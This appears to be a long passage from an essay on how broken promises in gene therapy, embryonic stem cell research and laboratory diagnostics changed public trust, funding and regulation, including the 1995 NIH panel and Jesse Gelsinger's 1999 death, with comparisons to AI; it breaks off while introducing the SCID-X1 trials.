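# How broken promises of medical breakthroughs changed public trust, funding and regulation, and what this predicts for AI

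## What was promised, what failed and how the effects can be measured

Gene therapy, embryonic stem cell research and laboratory diagnostics drew large sums of money and much public hope between the 1990s and the 2010s. Patients died in gene therapy trials, a celebrated stem cell scientist turned out to have invented results, and a much-admired company sold blood tests that did not work. Commentators have since treated these public failures as warnings about overpromising.

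A benefit claim is a public statement by researchers, companies or officials about the good a technology will do, often with a date. Overpromising means making benefit claims that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now make benefit claims while governments argue over safety rules for their products, and people on both sides of that argument cite the medical precedents. These precedents are useful only if we know what people promised, what went wrong, and which effects came from the broken promises rather than from other events in the same years.

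### Three fields and their promises

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. In the simplest case, the patient has inherited a faulty gene and doctors supply a working copy. Thompson (2000), in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explained that researchers isolate the gene and pack it into a vector, usually a virus that can no longer reproduce. The vector carries the gene into the cells, where it has to start working and keep working. On 14 September 1990, a team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) infused a four-year-old, Ashanthi DeSilva, with her own white blood cells, which they had altered in this way. She had severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), an inherited failure of the immune system.

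Enthusiasts hoped gene therapy would cure rare inherited illnesses, cancer and AIDS. DeSilva's mother wrote in her journal that evening that it was "A great day for medicine" (*A Thriving Pioneer of Gene Tests*, Los Angeles Times). DeSilva did well, but other scientists discounted the result because she had also begun taking a new drug that replaced her missing enzyme. Five years later, Orkin and Motulsky (1995), who chaired a review panel for the NIH, counted 597 people in gene transfer experiments and found no protocol with proven clinical benefit. Blaese, who had been one of DeSilva's doctors, conceded with Morgan in November 1999 that the early talk of a quick revolution in medicine "has clearly been wrong" (*Gene therapy*, Morgan and Blaese, 1999).

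Embryonic stem cells come from human embryos a few days old. They can multiply almost without limit in a dish and develop into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue, such as insulin-producing cells for people with diabetes and nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease. Scientists first isolated the human cells in 1998, and *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* uses the talk of a medical revolution that followed as a standard example of hype. Harvesting the cells normally destroys the embryo, which many people oppose whatever the medical benefit. Trinh and Turner (2025) note in *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* that few stem cell therapies of any kind have reached routine clinical use.

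Laboratory diagnostics are tests on blood, tissue or DNA that detect a disease or estimate the risk of one. Promises about them were just as large. *Spinning the Genome* (Caulfield, 2018) traces talk of a revolution and promises of near-term benefits back to the start of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. The company Theranos later offered hundreds of tests from a few drops of blood. A wrong result can harm patients indirectly, by leading a doctor to the wrong treatment, and the patient may never learn that the test was at fault.

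### A timeline, 1990 to 2026

- September 1990: The NIH team treats DeSilva in the first gene therapy trial.
- December 1995: Orkin and Motulsky's panel warns that overselling threatens gene therapy.
- November 1998: Scientists announce the first human embryonic stem cell lines.
- September 1999: Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, dies in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania.
- April 2000: French doctors report that gene therapy has restored the immune systems of four out of five babies with SCID.
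- From 2002: Leukaemia appears among children who received gene therapy for SCID in Europe; five of 20 fall ill and one dies.
- November 2004: California's voters approve $3 billion for stem cell research.
- January 2006: The journal *Science* retracts two papers by the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk, who had claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos.
- November 2012: The European Commission licenses Glybera, the first gene therapy on the market in either the European Union or the United States.
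- December 2013: The US Institute of Medicine advises the NIH to stop reviewing most gene therapy trials one by one, as Check Hayden (2013), in *Overhaul Recommended for Gene-Therapy Review*, reports.
- October 2015: The *Wall Street Journal* reports doubts about Theranos's technology; the company closes in 2018.
- December 2017: The FDA licenses Luxturna, a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness.
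- November 2018: The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announces the birth of gene-edited twins, and scientists around the world condemn him, as Braun and Meacham (2019), in *The trust game*, recount.
- May 2024: The FDA issues a rule to review tests that laboratories develop for their own use; a federal court strikes it down in March 2025.
- Early 2025: Public trust in science in the United States begins a steep fall, which Chan (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Science*, documents.
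- September 2026: A new paper by Pawel Sobkowicz, a Polish researcher, revives the argument that hype uses up public trust.

### Who oversees what in the United States

In 1995 the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on research related to gene therapy, and Orkin and Motulsky thought industry was by then spending more. The NIH also ran the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which dated from the 1970s, when the first gene cloning experiments alarmed the public. The RAC debated proposed trials in public. Thompson credits those debates with calming the early opposition to genetic engineering, but says the committee could do little about scientists who ignored the rules.

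The FDA decides whether a new treatment may enter trials and, later, whether a company may sell it. It can also stop a trial with an order called a clinical hold. Philip Noguchi, who ran the FDA's gene therapy division in 2000, told Thompson that almost all the early gene therapists had their trials put on hold because they could not supply enough information about products they had made themselves.

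Diagnostics fall partly under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which sets quality standards for laboratories but does not require the government to approve each test. The FDA has its own requirements, but for decades it chose not to enforce them on most laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. Such tests could therefore reach patients without the FDA having examined them.

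Embryonic stem cell research had no product ready for licensing in its early years, and the American dispute was over whether the NIH should be allowed to fund it. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scandals in these fields were therefore handled by different authorities, and a count of new FDA rules, for example, would miss most of what happened in stem cell research.

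### Four things that "backlash" can mean

Claims of a public backlash tend to combine several attitudes that pollsters can ask about separately. Nerlich (2012) argued on a University of Nottingham blog that the supposed link between hype and trust is extremely hard to study because everything depends on how one defines "hype", "public" and "trust".

Public trust here means the belief that the people running a field are competent and honest. Survey researchers often divide it further. The questionnaire behind *An anchor in troubled times*, a German study of trust in scientists, asked about expertise, integrity and benevolence, so a respondent could rate scientists high on one and low on another. In the US surveys reported in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, large majorities were confident that scientists give trustworthy information, but most respondents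 also expected scientists to hide a finding that hurt the organisation running the study.

Trust can change while moral acceptance, meaning whether people think the work ought to be done at all, stays the same. *The commercialization of university-based research* quotes an Australian study of attitudes to stem cell research, which found that support and trust fell when a private organisation did the work with private money, "[r]egardless of where scientists source their cells". The funding changed people's view of the scientists separately from the moral question of where the cells came from.

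Willingness to use a product is a third attitude, and it depends heavily on how ill a person is and what alternatives exist. Demand for regulation is a fourth. Survey research on AI has started to separate these attitudes. The literature review in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) distinguishes trust in a technology, which rests mostly on whether it works, from trust in the institutions that build it, which rests on their intentions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 US survey of 1,099 people and treated trust in AI companies and government, trust in the technology and perceived risk as separate predictors of support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it.

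An invented respondent, Ruth, shows how far the four can diverge. Her nephew has a severe inherited immune disease. A pollster calls her in the spring of 1999 and again in the summer of 2000, and she answers on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

| Question | 1999 | 2000 | Reason for her second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust gene therapy researchers? | 4 | 2 | She has read that some of them failed to report harm to patients |
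| Is it morally acceptable to alter a patient's genes? | 4 | 4 | She never objected, and a death in a trial does not bear on it |
| Would you want your nephew to join a trial? | 2 | 4 | French doctors have reported recoveries in babies with a similar disease |
| Should the rules be stricter? | 2 | 5 | She wants somebody to watch the researchers |

Reporting only the first row would suggest a collapse in support, while reporting only the third would suggest a surge. Averaging the first three rows into an index of "support for gene therapy" would give 3.3 in both years and show no change. Ruth's answer to the last question is easy to misread as hostility, but she wants the trials to continue. Support for AI safety rules is similar to that last question and ambiguous in the same way, since it could well rise when people lose trust in developers.

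### The backlash thesis and its rival

The backlash thesis is that a field loses public trust, money and freedom to operate when its overpromising is exposed. For gene therapy, it goes back at least to Orkin and Motulsky, whose panel found that investigators and their sponsors had oversold their results, creating a widespread and mistaken impression of success. The panel wrote that such portrayals "threaten confidence in the integrity of the field" and might hold back real treatments. Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* recorded companies' displeasure with the criticism. Harold Varmus, the NIH director who had commissioned the review, defended it in a speech a few years later, saying that expectations had to come down "to avoid premature loss of public support". Strickland covered the speech for the trade newsletter *BioWorld Today*.

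Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, makes the most ambitious version of the argument that broken promises erode trust in science. He argues that each forgotten promise does a little damage, and that people become disappointed with science as a whole. Polls can still show high average trust because the damage appears in pockets, such as people who refuse a particular vaccine, until the institution collapses quite suddenly. This would explain why the polls look better than warnings about lost trust would suggest. It also makes the argument hard to test, because steady polls no longer count against it, and Sobkowicz himself accepts that nobody has yet built indicators that would detect the hidden damage.

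He supports the claim that "hype spends down public trust" by citing Master and Resnik's *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (2013). The Office of Research Integrity, the US government body that deals with research misconduct, cites the same two writers when it warns of further erosion of trust. Both treat as evidence the work of writers who were calling for evidence, since Master and Resnik wrote that many scholars claim such an effect while little is known about it.

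The recollections of people in the fields are better evidence. In Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*, the gene therapy researcher Jude Samulski recalls that in the mid-2000s he avoided the words "gene therapy" and said he worked on "biological nanoparticles". Outside medicine, Bakker and Budde's *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* describes hydrogen researchers who struggled to get private money after a decade of hype and blamed their own earlier promises.

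The rival view is that hope and support survive broken promises, because people still want a cure when it is late. Parents of sick children kept coming to Samulski's field after the deaths and leukaemias, and they set up foundations that kept laboratories open. In the mid-1990s, Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?* had already listed drug companies buying into gene therapy firms although clinical benefits were slow to appear. Exaggeration alone also seems to have little effect on scientists' standing. In the experiment behind *The hype effect*, 622 people in the United States each watched one of ten news videos about AI, and the amount of hype in the video had only limited direct effect on how credible they found the scientists. But the experiment tested hype before anyone had been let down, and the backlash thesis is about what happens afterwards.

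The sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about the future attract money, people and favourable rules in the present, offers a way to reconcile the two views. By the time a promise fails, it may already have paid for buildings, careers and research programmes. In the hydrogen case, according to *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), disappointment did harm mostly where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. If that also holds in medicine, the damage from a scandal should depend on how well established the field already was.

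Accounts of gene therapy's survival come from researchers who stayed in the field, while those whose laboratories closed are rarely interviewed. The opposing popular account, as in Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025), blames one death for a slowdown that had several possible causes.

### Why before and after is not enough

The FDA halted every gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in January 2000. Two months later the Nasdaq index, which included most young American biotechnology companies, peaked, and by October 2002 it had lost more than three-quarters of its value. Investment in gene therapy fell steeply between 1999 and 2002, but it would have done so even if Gelsinger had lived, so comparing those years does not show how much his death reduced investment.

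One way to separate the effect of a scandal from that of the market is to compare the field with a similar one that went through the same market without the scandal. Suppose, with invented figures, that investment in gene therapy companies fell from $100 million in 1999 to $40 million in 2002, while investment in comparable biotechnology companies with no stake in gene therapy fell from $100 million to $55 million. The second group's fall of $45 million is an estimate of the market's effect, which leaves $15 million of gene therapy's $60 million fall for whatever was peculiar to that field. Economists call this method difference in differences, and it assumes that funding for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the scandal. That assumption is doubtful for gene therapy, because its trials had been disappointing people since the mid-1990s. Investors may have been leaving because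 the treatments did not work, in which case the method would overstate the scandal's effect. It would understate the effect if the scandal also frightened investors away from biotechnology in general, since the comparison group's fall would then include some of the damage.

Surveys also need a point of comparison. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes a decline in American confidence in science that was no worse than the decline for many other institutions, so a pollster who asked only about scientists might have blamed something scientists did. Chan documents a steep fall since early 2025, which would likewise distort any comparison of polls on a single field from before and after that date.

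Even a direct count of behaviour can mislead. Noguchi told Thompson in 2000 that participation in gene therapy trials was "way down because the public is not sure what to make of this". He was well placed to know, but his own agency, the regulator, had just suspended trials at several centres, and other research groups had paused theirs voluntarily. Patients cannot join a trial that has stopped, so the fall in numbers reflects these stoppages as well as patients' reluctance.

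## How medical promises come to be inflated

Cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with mucus, was an early target of gene therapy. Researchers used adenovirus, which naturally infects the airways, to carry genes into lung cells, and it did so efficiently in animals. According to a retrospective in the trade magazine GEN (2011), these results and the first trials in patients raised expectations "far in excess of the reality of the science".

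The animal result showed only that the gene could get into the cells. A treatment also needs the gene to keep working in enough cells, and the patient's immune system to tolerate the virus. Mice could not show whether diseased lungs would recover because, as Orkin and Motulsky's panel pointed out, mice with the faulty gene suffer from blocked bowels but have healthy lungs. The RAC had nevertheless approved 11 cystic fibrosis protocols by June 1995. That autumn, researchers reported that the usual gene treatment had produced no corrective change in patients. Michael Knowles, who led the trial, told Time, "You don't usually hit a home run the first time."

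### Who gains from a hopeful claim

Scientists have intellectual as well as financial reasons for optimism. James Wilson, who directed the Institute for Human Gene Therapy at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1990s, later told Scientific American that he and his colleagues "were drawn into the simplicity of the concept". The idea of gene therapy is easy to believe and easy to explain to funders and reporters.

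Researchers also compete for money. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) quotes a senior biotechnology researcher in Scotland as saying that when people are chasing funds "the pressure is to hype". Public funders face similar pressure. Orkin and Motulsky's panel found that the NIH was spending about 5 per cent of its own laboratories' budget on gene therapy, against 1 per cent of the money it gave to outside scientists. The panel urged the directors of the NIH's institutes not to take up research merely because it looked "hot".

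Ties to companies give researchers another reason to rush into trials. According to Time, nearly every investigator running a gene therapy trial in 1995 had some tie to a biotechnology firm, and Wall Street was more interested in trials in patients than in laboratory results, however promising. A company could therefore benefit from starting a trial before anyone knew whether the treatment worked. Some critics suspected doctors of rushing into trials in the hope that a large drug company would buy their firm.

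Researchers probably could not have avoided this arrangement. Making a retrovirus vector, the most common kind, to the standard required for patients cost $100,000 or more, which most university laboratories could not afford. French Anderson, one of the leaders of DeSilva's trial, told BioWorld in 1995 that "we couldn't possibly have offered gene therapy treatments except through companies".

Universities then tell the press. *Gene Therapy's Growing Pains* (Marshall, 1995) collected several months of announcements. In July 1995 Johns Hopkins University announced that gene therapy "May One Day Help Doctors Fix Ailing Hearts", and three days later the University of Chicago announced that it boosted radiation treatment for cancer. *Fortune* had already run a feature on a gene therapy company under the headline "The Birth of a Megamarket". The Johns Hopkins wording is careful enough not to be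 false, but a reader who sees a dozen such headlines in a year will probably remember the promised treatment and forget the "may".

Journalists have their own interest in a good story. At a conference in 2006, Tim Radford, science editor of the *Guardian* during the British stem cell debate, admitted to hype. *Questioning Hype, Rescuing Hope?* (Kitzinger, 2008) quotes his explanation that nobody wins headlines by describing "an expensive laboratory based technology" that will bring years of frustration. He recalled that scientists had courted him and his colleagues, and that the journalists became "willing co-conspirators".

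Patients and their families have the most at stake in a medical promise, and they also help to make it. A government regulator told Brown and Michael that British kidney patients' associations pushed very hard in the 1990s for xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, until they learned about the obstacles. Celebrities with an illness or injury, such as the paralysed actor Christopher Reeve, gave campaigns for stem cell research a public face.

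Penalties for being wrong might restrain inflated promises, but there are few. One of the main British companies in xenotransplantation expected to start clinical trials in 1996 but missed that date. Brown and Michael argue that entrepreneurs can profit from a rise in share value now without having to fulfil the long-term promise that caused it. When expectations fade, entrepreneurs can move on to another field, and investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the loss. Brown and Michael describe how the market works but do not measure how many promoters escaped and how many failed with their companies.

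### How promises can help to fulfil themselves

Sociologists of expectations study how people use forecasts before events prove them right or wrong. Brown and Michael describe this as looking at the future instead of into it. Harro van Lente calls such forecasts "forceful futures", a phrase that *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) uses in its study of gene therapy. Van Lente compares a technological promise to an unwritten contract. Once enough people accept that a treatment is coming, funders set money aside for it, young scientists train in it and officials prepare rules for it. Each commitment gives others more reason to join, and together they make the treatment more likely to arrive. On this view, claiming that a treatment will bring a benefit is partly a way of bringing that benefit about.

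Xenotransplantation shows how far medical promises can be inflated. In the early 1990s researchers learned to give animals genes that marked their tissues as human, and hoped that the human immune system would then accept a pig's heart or kidney. One researcher interviewed by Brown and Michael recalled heart surgeons talking as if everybody would automatically get a pig heart at fifty. A large drug company invested, partly because the first patients would need its drugs for suppressing the immune system. The government's regulatory committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone assumed that the field would be about whole organs and not about cells for the brain.

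The promise of pig organ transplants brought in money and helped shape the regulator. Researchers had thought that once they overcame the first violent rejection, a pig organ would behave like one from another person, but they then ran into further immune barriers. By the time of the interviews, nearly everyone considered the early forecasts naive.

This limits what the sociology of expectations can explain. It explains well how a field with no product gains money, staff and favorable rules, but does little to predict which promises will come true. It is also hard to test. Cases in which money followed a promise are easy to find, but the money might have come anyway because the science was good, and nobody can observe the same field without the promise.

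The interviews are more useful for showing who believes the promises. Brown and Michael borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which confidence is highest among people who rely on results without having produced them. Researchers at the bench have more doubts because they know how fragile their results are, and so do outsiders who object to the work or have a competing technique. Investors and patients are often in the confident group, and a scientist can join it by putting on what Brown and Michael call an "entrepreneurial hat". The same scientist may be cautious in the laboratory and sure of success in front of investors without feeling any contradiction.

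Disappointment with one medical promise does not always make people distrust the next. A kidney surgeon who admitted that he had misjudged xenotransplantation expected stem cell research to move quite quickly, because putting a pig kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do" and stem cells faced no such obstacle. The chair of a British kidney patients' organisation thought patients had also moved their hopes from xenotransplantation to stem cells. The Scottish researcher, who was closer to the laboratory work, predicted that stem cells would run into the same problems. The paper draws on a handful of interviews, but they fit the view that people stay hopeful after broken promises, and they suggest that people may do so by moving their hopes to another field.

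### The NIH panel of 1995

By 1995 Varmus, the NIH director, had begun to doubt that gene therapy was fulfilling its promise. At a public meeting in May he said there was "still little or no evidence of therapeutic benefit in patients", or even in animals. Marshall reported that Varmus deliberately filled the panel that Orkin and Motulsky chaired with scientists who were not running a gene therapy company or trial. The panel delivered its findings on 7 December.

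The RAC had by then approved 106 protocols, of which 51 were for cancer, 20 for inherited disorders, eight for HIV and two for other diseases. The remaining 25 were "marking" studies, which were not meant to treat anyone. Doctors tagged cells with a gene to track where they went, for example to learn whether a returning tumour had grown from cells in a bone marrow transplant.

Orkin and Motulsky described the studies that people called clinical trials as small experiments to see whether a method was feasible and safe. The studies had too few controls to show whether patients did better than they would have done on ordinary treatment. Investigators had often delivered the gene to very few cells, and had checked for it with methods so sensitive that they could detect amounts too small to matter. Nor had anyone permanently cured a genetic disease in an animal by treating its body cells. The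 lack of proven benefit therefore did not show that gene therapy could not work, but it did mean that claims of success were unsupported.

The panel's complaint about overselling covered "academic, federal, or industrial" sponsors, and so the NIH itself. The panel called the danger to patients an even greater concern than the field's reputation. People with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs if they thought a cure was near, and couples at risk of having a child with a fatal inherited disease might go ahead, believing that doctors would soon be able to treat it. Orkin made the same point when he presented the report, saying that patients who think gene therapy is coming soon "think they can relax on their current therapy" (The Cancer Letter, 1995).

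The panel had no survey of what the public believed. Its members wrote that they sensed that the public had little understanding of the difficulties. They had read the research and heard from the people who did it, so they were well placed to judge what colleagues were claiming, and their account of the overselling deserves considerable weight. Their account of its effect on the public was an informed impression, and the loss of support was a prediction.

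Their recommendations fell into three groups:

- On research, the panel wanted more work on vectors, on how genes stay active after delivery, on animal models and on the basic biology of disease. Trials should continue, but to the same standard as any other clinical research.
- On money, it judged the NIH's $200 million a year appropriate and opposed special treatment. Gene therapy proposals should compete with all other research, without review committees of their own and without any expansion of the existing gene therapy centres.
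- On publicity, it asked scientists and their supporters to be "more restrained" in public, and called on research institutions, companies and the press to explain the limits of gene therapy along with its promise.

The advice on publicity relied on people's goodwill, because nothing enforced it. The advice on money was more likely to change behaviour, because scientists who have to compete with every other field for funding gain less from putting "gene therapy" on an application.

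### Industry's objections and Varmus's verdict

Companies accepted part of the criticism. Alan Smith, head of research at the gene therapy company Genzyme, agreed that the field needed more basic research and that hype did not help. But he told Brown, who covered the industry's response for *The Scientist*, that "part of running a business is getting funded, and hype wouldn't be unheard of". He added that people had accused the whole biotechnology industry of hype in the early days. He implied that a company has to raise money before it has proof, because it needs the money to get the proof.

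The panel agreed with defenders of early trials that animals could not answer every question, but objected that investigators designed too many trials in a way that taught them little. Ronald Crystal, who was working on cystic fibrosis in New York, had defended the trials to Time that autumn by saying that "Humans are not big mice" and that researchers therefore had to go back and forth between laboratory and clinic. The panel also cited cystic fibrosis, where studies in patients had revealed a stronger reaction to the adenovirus vector than researchers had expected. That reaction is hard to reconcile with Anderson's assurance to BioWorld, earlier in 1995, that more than 600 patients worldwide had enrolled "without any reported or reportable side-effects".

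In a keynote address to the American Society of Gene Therapy in mid-1999, Varmus said he had set up the panel partly because of "hyperbolic claims by overly enthusiastic scientists and the journalists who listen to them". He thought researchers had since taken its advice seriously and that there had been "a significant readjustment in public expectations". Funding for gene therapy had risen by 80 per cent since 1995, according to Strickland's report of the speech. The number of trials had not fallen, though its growth had slowed.

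These figures don't fit the simplest version of the backlash thesis. Funding for gene therapy grew after the NIH, the country's main funder of medical research, told the public that scientists were overselling it. The NIH's whole budget was growing too, so the rise did not purely reflect its view of gene therapy. Varmus was also judging the results of his own initiative, and he offered no polling to show that the public had changed its mind. The episode does suggest that a field can survive having its exaggerated claims exposed when its own funder exposes them and offers a plan for better research, and when no patient has died. Jesse Gelsinger died a few months after the speech, in a trial at the institute run by Wilson, who was the society's president at the time.

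Any restraint the panel had achieved among gene therapists did not extend to politicians. On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, joined the leaders of the two rival sequencing teams to announce a working draft of the human genome. Clinton called it the start of "a new era of genetic medicine", and said it was conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would "know the term cancer only as a constellation of stars". The White House expected genome science to revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Hilberg and colleagues judge what followed against these statements. Gene therapy eventually reached some patients with rare diseases, but the first treatments took much longer than the announcement had suggested, and they are very expensive.

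### "Can", "could" and "hope"

Clinton's word "conceivable" committed him to nothing, and other speakers that year also made promises that were not quite predictions. In Britain, the official Donaldson report had recommended allowing scientists to use embryos, including cloned ones, for stem cell research, and Parliament had to decide whether to change the law. Research bodies and patients' groups coordinated their press releases, and opponents of embryo research campaigned against them. *Forecasting science futures* (Kitzinger and Williams, 2005) examines how both sides talked about the future in the national press and on television news.

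Supporters of the research forecast treatments "within 5 to 10 years" and used "can" and "could" much more often than "may" or "might". "Stem cells could cure Parkinson's disease" implies that the cells already have that power, while "stem cells might cure Parkinson's disease" leaves open that they may not. The name "therapeutic cloning" had a similar effect because it presented an experiment that had treated nobody as a therapy. One member of parliament argued that future generations should not "needlessly be condemned" to suffering, which assumed that a cure was achievable.

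"Hope" was the most useful word. Scientists could express hope for a cure without predicting one, and if no cure arrived, they had said nothing untrue. Kitzinger, looking back on the study, calls this an escape clause. Supporters also treated hope as a right, so anyone who opposed the research seemed to be taking it away from the sick. Yet the same supporters dismissed the prospects of rival research on adult stem cells, which required no embryos, as "mere hope".

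The study explains how people can avoid answering for a promise later, and Kitzinger found the next stage in 2004 and 2005. When Hwang's team in South Korea announced the cloning results that *Science* later retracted, British broadcasters and researchers began to describe the earlier claims as merely theoretical. Alison Murdoch, who worked on cloning in Newcastle, said that what had been "only a theoretical possibility" was now a realistic option. Supporters of the research had not described it that way in 2000. Playing down the old promise made the new one look like progress, and nobody had to explain why the first had been so confident.

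The wording shows that speakers in this debate exaggerated mainly through emphasis and implication, so a search for false statements would miss much of the overpromising. We cannot tell from the wording what viewers believed, and some may have discounted the forecasts as they would advertising.

### The case for optimism

A serious argument for inflated promises is that research that takes decades needs funding long before it works, and people will pay for it only if somebody describes what they may get in return. Radford said of embryonic stem cells that the story "had to be told before it happened, or it might never happen". Orkin and Motulsky's panel noted that bone marrow and organ transplants took more than two decades to develop, with frequent failures that provoked widespread scepticism. If surgeons had promised only what they could prove in the early years, they might have lost their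 funding before they learned how to prevent rejection.

The argument is strongest where money is the obstacle, but the panel saw no sign that a lack of funds was holding back clinical work in gene therapy. It found that the field lacked good vectors and basic knowledge, which researchers had given lower priority in their enthusiasm for trials. Optimism about one approach also draws effort away from others. The panel's example was the statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that came out of painstaking research into how the body regulates cholesterol. The panel thought that scientists might not have discovered statins in the climate of 1995, when they saw each new disease gene mainly as a candidate for gene therapy.

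One can accept much of the defence without endorsing the forecasts. Orkin and Motulsky made an optimistic case for funding gene therapy, writing of its "extraordinary potential, in the long-term" and comparing it with antibiotics and vaccines, but they declined to predict when patients would benefit. Restraint works best when everybody practises it, though. A researcher who takes the panel's advice may lose a grant or an investor to rivals who go on forecasting treatments in five years.

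## Gene therapy: deaths and leukaemias in clinical trials

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, died on 17 September 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Orkin and Motulsky's panel had worried about patients who might come to depend on gene therapy before it worked, but Gelsinger controlled his inherited liver disease with a strict diet and drugs. He had volunteered for a trial that could do little for his own health.

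His death, the investigators' failure to report warning signs, and the years of inflated promises about gene therapy could each have made people angry. According to the backlash thesis, the promises caused the anger. Later cases involve the same three factors in different proportions, so comparing them gives some idea of how much each one matters.

### The trial at the University of Pennsylvania

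The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and the liver uses several enzymes to turn that ammonia into harmless urea. People with ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency have too little of one of these enzymes, or none, so ammonia builds up in their blood and can cause brain damage, coma and death. The most common form kills newborn boys, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Researchers Seek Answers After Gene-Therapy Patient Dies*. Gelsinger had a mild form.

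James Wilson ran the trial with the paediatrician Mark Batshaw and the surgeon Steven Raper. They enrolled adults with a partial deficiency instead of dying babies, partly because the university's bioethicist, Arthur Caplan, thought that desperate parents could not give free consent. The trial therefore put fairly healthy people at risk.

The trial aimed to find the highest dose that patients could tolerate, according to its entry in CDEK, a database of drug trials. The investigators treated volunteers in groups of three, watched each group for three weeks and then gave the next group a higher dose. They ran a catheter from the groin into an artery of the liver and infused an adenovirus that carried a working OTC gene. Adenovirus enters liver cells readily, but *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* explains that the new gene stays outside the chromosomes, so dividing cells can lose it, and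 that the virus provokes a strong immune response. Even the highest dose produced too little enzyme to treat the disease, according to The Scientist's *Investigators ponder what went wrong*.

Gelsinger, the 18th volunteer, received the highest dose, about 38 trillion virus particles, on 13 September. Within a day he had a severe immune reaction. His blood level of interleukin-6, a chemical signal that drives inflammation, stayed high. His organs failed one after another, and he died four days after the infusion.

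Batshaw told The Scientist that it "was like falling off a cliff". The earlier volunteers had suffered fevers and aches, and he and his colleagues had seen no sign that liver damage rose with the dose. Another volunteer had received as much of the virus as Gelsinger and recovered. *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* describes a later experiment in which researchers mixed the vector with blood that Gelsinger gave before the infusion and added it to immune cells. The cells released very large amounts of interleukin-6, so something already in his blood may have made him unusually vulnerable.

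Before the trial, two rhesus monkeys had died of similar liver damage, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. The FDA also concluded that several earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the investigators should have stopped and consulted the agency. The team had good reason to fear that somebody would suffer a severe liver injury, though it probably could not have foreseen Gelsinger's reaction.

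### What the investigators did not report

FDA inspectors found that the team had failed to report significant safety information, had not properly informed volunteers and had enrolled patients who did not qualify. The team had also changed the protocol before the university's ethics board approved the changes, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. Gelsinger himself did not qualify, because the ammonia in his blood exceeded the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. The consent form he signed did not mention the monkeys' deaths.

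Wilson had also founded a company, Genovo, which helped to fund his institute and had rights to commercialise its discoveries. Both he and the university held shares in it. Nobody has shown that money influenced any particular decision in the trial, but critics objected that someone with a financial stake in its success should not have been judging whether it was safe to continue.

The family sued for negligence in September 2000 and settled about six weeks later for an undisclosed sum, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn, Gelsingers settle lawsuit* (2000) reported. The federal government alleged that the team had made false statements and claims to the authorities between July 1998 and September 1999, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). The university agreed to pay $517,496, and the Children's National Medical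 Center in Washington, where Batshaw had worked, agreed to pay $514,622. The settlement also placed restrictions on the three researchers. The university and its researchers admitted nothing and maintained that their conduct had been lawful, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case* recorded. Most of the alleged false statements came before Gelsinger's infusion, so the government could have brought much the same case if he had lived, but it probably would never have investigated.

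Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the doctors for more than two months after the death. He turned against them in December 1999, when he learned at a public RAC meeting that gene therapy had not been working in patients. In his essay *Jesse's Intent*, he recalled that the investigators had told him of a volunteer whose ability to clear ammonia had improved by half. He had known from the start that the trial carried some risk. He was angry because he felt that the team had misled him about both the benefits and the risks, partly by leaving things out. He still supported the research. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *For Gelsingers, closure is finally at hand* (2000), he said that he had never wanted anyone to lose their job, and that the researchers first had to "admit what they have done".

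### Unreported deaths in other trials

On 3 November 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that researchers in other gene therapy trials had not told the NIH about six deaths. The researchers blamed the patients' underlying illnesses, and may well have been right, since many people in these trials were gravely ill. But the NIH required investigators to report serious adverse events promptly, and the RAC could then discuss them in public. The FDA kept the reports it received confidential, so if an investigator told only the FDA, other researchers and their patients would not learn of a death.

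The NIH then asked researchers who used adenovirus vectors to review their records. They had seen 691 serious adverse events and had reported only 39 of them, about one in 18, as the rules required. Many of the events came from the patients' diseases, so these figures do not measure the harm that gene therapy did. But the failure to report went far beyond Pennsylvania, and defenders of the field could no longer plausibly describe the Gelsinger case as one team's lapse.

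### Leukaemia in children with SCID-X1

The French babies whose recovery had encouraged gene therapists in April 2000 had SCID-X1, the most common form of severe combined immunodeficiency. Boys with SCID-X1 have a fault in the gene IL2RG, which cells need to make part of the receptors for several immune signals. They have no T cells, their B cells do not work, and without treatment they usually die in early childhood. A bone marrow transplant from a matching brother or sister can cure them. The French and British trials enrolled boys without such a donor.

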